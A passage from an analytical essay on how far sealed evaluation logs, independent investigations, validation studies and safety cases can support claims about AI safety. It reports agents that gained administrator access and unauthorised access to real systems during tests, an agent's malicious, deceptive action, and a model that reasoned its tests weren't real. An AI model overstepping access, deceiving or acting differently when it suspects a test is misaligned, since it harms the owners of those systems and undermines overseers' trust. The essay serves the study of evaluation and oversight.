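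The investigators first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196, and METR says the return visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly. Every transcript in the first set may have been genuine, but the investigators' conclusions still depended on which ones OpenAI had picked.

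The investigators could not fully establish that the records were intact. OpenAI collected the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it out. If somebody had sent hashes of the messages to an outside party each hour, they could have ruled out most later changes.

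Three people also could not read everything, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR reports that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but is not confident that it would have detected them.

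The investigation also covered only seven agreed questions and ended at 13 July, so it did not examine the changed evaluation settings. Outsiders depend on OpenAI's own account of those settings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. Commenters on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that the report was not really independent, because OpenAI had this power and METR needed future access. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back for more data.

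The complaint about redaction is the weaker one. METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. The agreement let it state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation, and it reported that OpenAI had not. But METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected its judgement calls while drafting. The limits on scope are more serious, because disclosure cannot make up for questions that the investigators were not allowed to examine.

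### Where the missing support can come from

Independent reproduction can show whether a result was a fluke or depended on one team's software. After its July incident, AISI built simulated copies of the original test and found that Mythos 5 again often reasoned that its targets weren't real. Nobody could do the equivalent at OpenAI, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model most involved in the attack and barred its own researchers from using it.

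A second team that uses the same questions and grader will repeat any mistakes in them. For the chatbot, the second team would do better to write its own questions and have doctors score the answers.

Validation studies check how accurate an evaluation is, much as forensic laboratories try their tools on material with known contents. Suppose doctors reread a random 200 of the 1,960 answers that the grader passed, and find four dangerous ones. That suggests the grader missed about 39 dangerous answers in total, with a plausible range from 15 to nearly 100. A few days of work could therefore show that the true score is probably nearer 96% than 98%.

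Checking what the test measures takes longer. Its scores should agree with those of other tests of medical safety, and should not simply follow scores for something else, such as general knowledge or willingness to refuse. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) calls these two checks convergent and discriminant validity, and applies them to 56 benchmarks. The most direct check would compare the chatbot's test results with the harm that doctors and users report after its release.

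Outside auditors can look for problems that the developer has missed or would rather not find, but they need access to more than the log. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work on OpenAI's premises, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes an earlier METR report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and their reasoning. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the report. Auditors with this kind of access can examine the grader, try harder to bring out a model's abilities and compare tests with internal use. They still depend on the company's permission and could lose access if it disliked their findings.

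A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. For the chatbot, the developer would have to state each of the five steps as a separate claim and attach evidence to it. A critic could then see, for example, that the developer had validated the grader but never compared the test questions with real ones.

OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any of its frontier reinforcement learning runs continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

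OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November) describes safeguards from training to release. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Such measures could strengthen a safety case because they do not rely on the model behaving well. If a dangerous model passes a test it should have failed, containment may still limit the harm.

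The containment needs its own evidence, though, as the July incident showed. Evaluations are still the main evidence in developers' safety cases, according to *EvalDetectBench*, so weaknesses in the evaluations weaken the safety case too. Unless an outsider can reject the argument, the developer alone judges whether its safety case is good enough.

### Correcting the claim later

Someone who favours sealed logs could accept all of this and reply that intact records make correction possible. If the developer had kept only the 98% figure, nobody could find the grader's mistakes, but it also kept the 2,000 answers, so anyone with a better grader can rescore them in an afternoon.

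Anthropic's search for past incidents supports this reply, because it was possible only because Anthropic had kept its old transcripts. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The scan missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, and these contained a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

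The reply is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | What a complete, intact log makes possible later | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Somebody can score the same answers again | A reliable judge of which answers are dangerous |
| Measurement | Experts can reread the questions and narrow the claim | Answers to questions that nobody asked |
| Full ability | Readers can spot broken tools and some cheating | Results with better prompts, better tools or more time |
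| Behaviour outside the test | Readers can count how often the model mentioned a test | Behaviour when the model does not suspect one |
| Real use | The developer can reweight the scores to match users' questions | Reports of what happened to users |

Even when records are perfectly sealed, these corrections depend on the developer keeping them and letting someone read them. Anthropic found the fourth incident because it had kept the transcripts and was preparing to show them to an outsider. A seal would have mattered if someone had suspected that the transcripts were altered, as METR did with the messages at OpenAI.

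Correction can also come late. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. If the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, and 2% of them are dangerous answers that its grader misses, about 200 dangerous answers reach users every day. Somebody who rescored the log a month after release would get the right figure, but by then users would have received about 6,000 of them.
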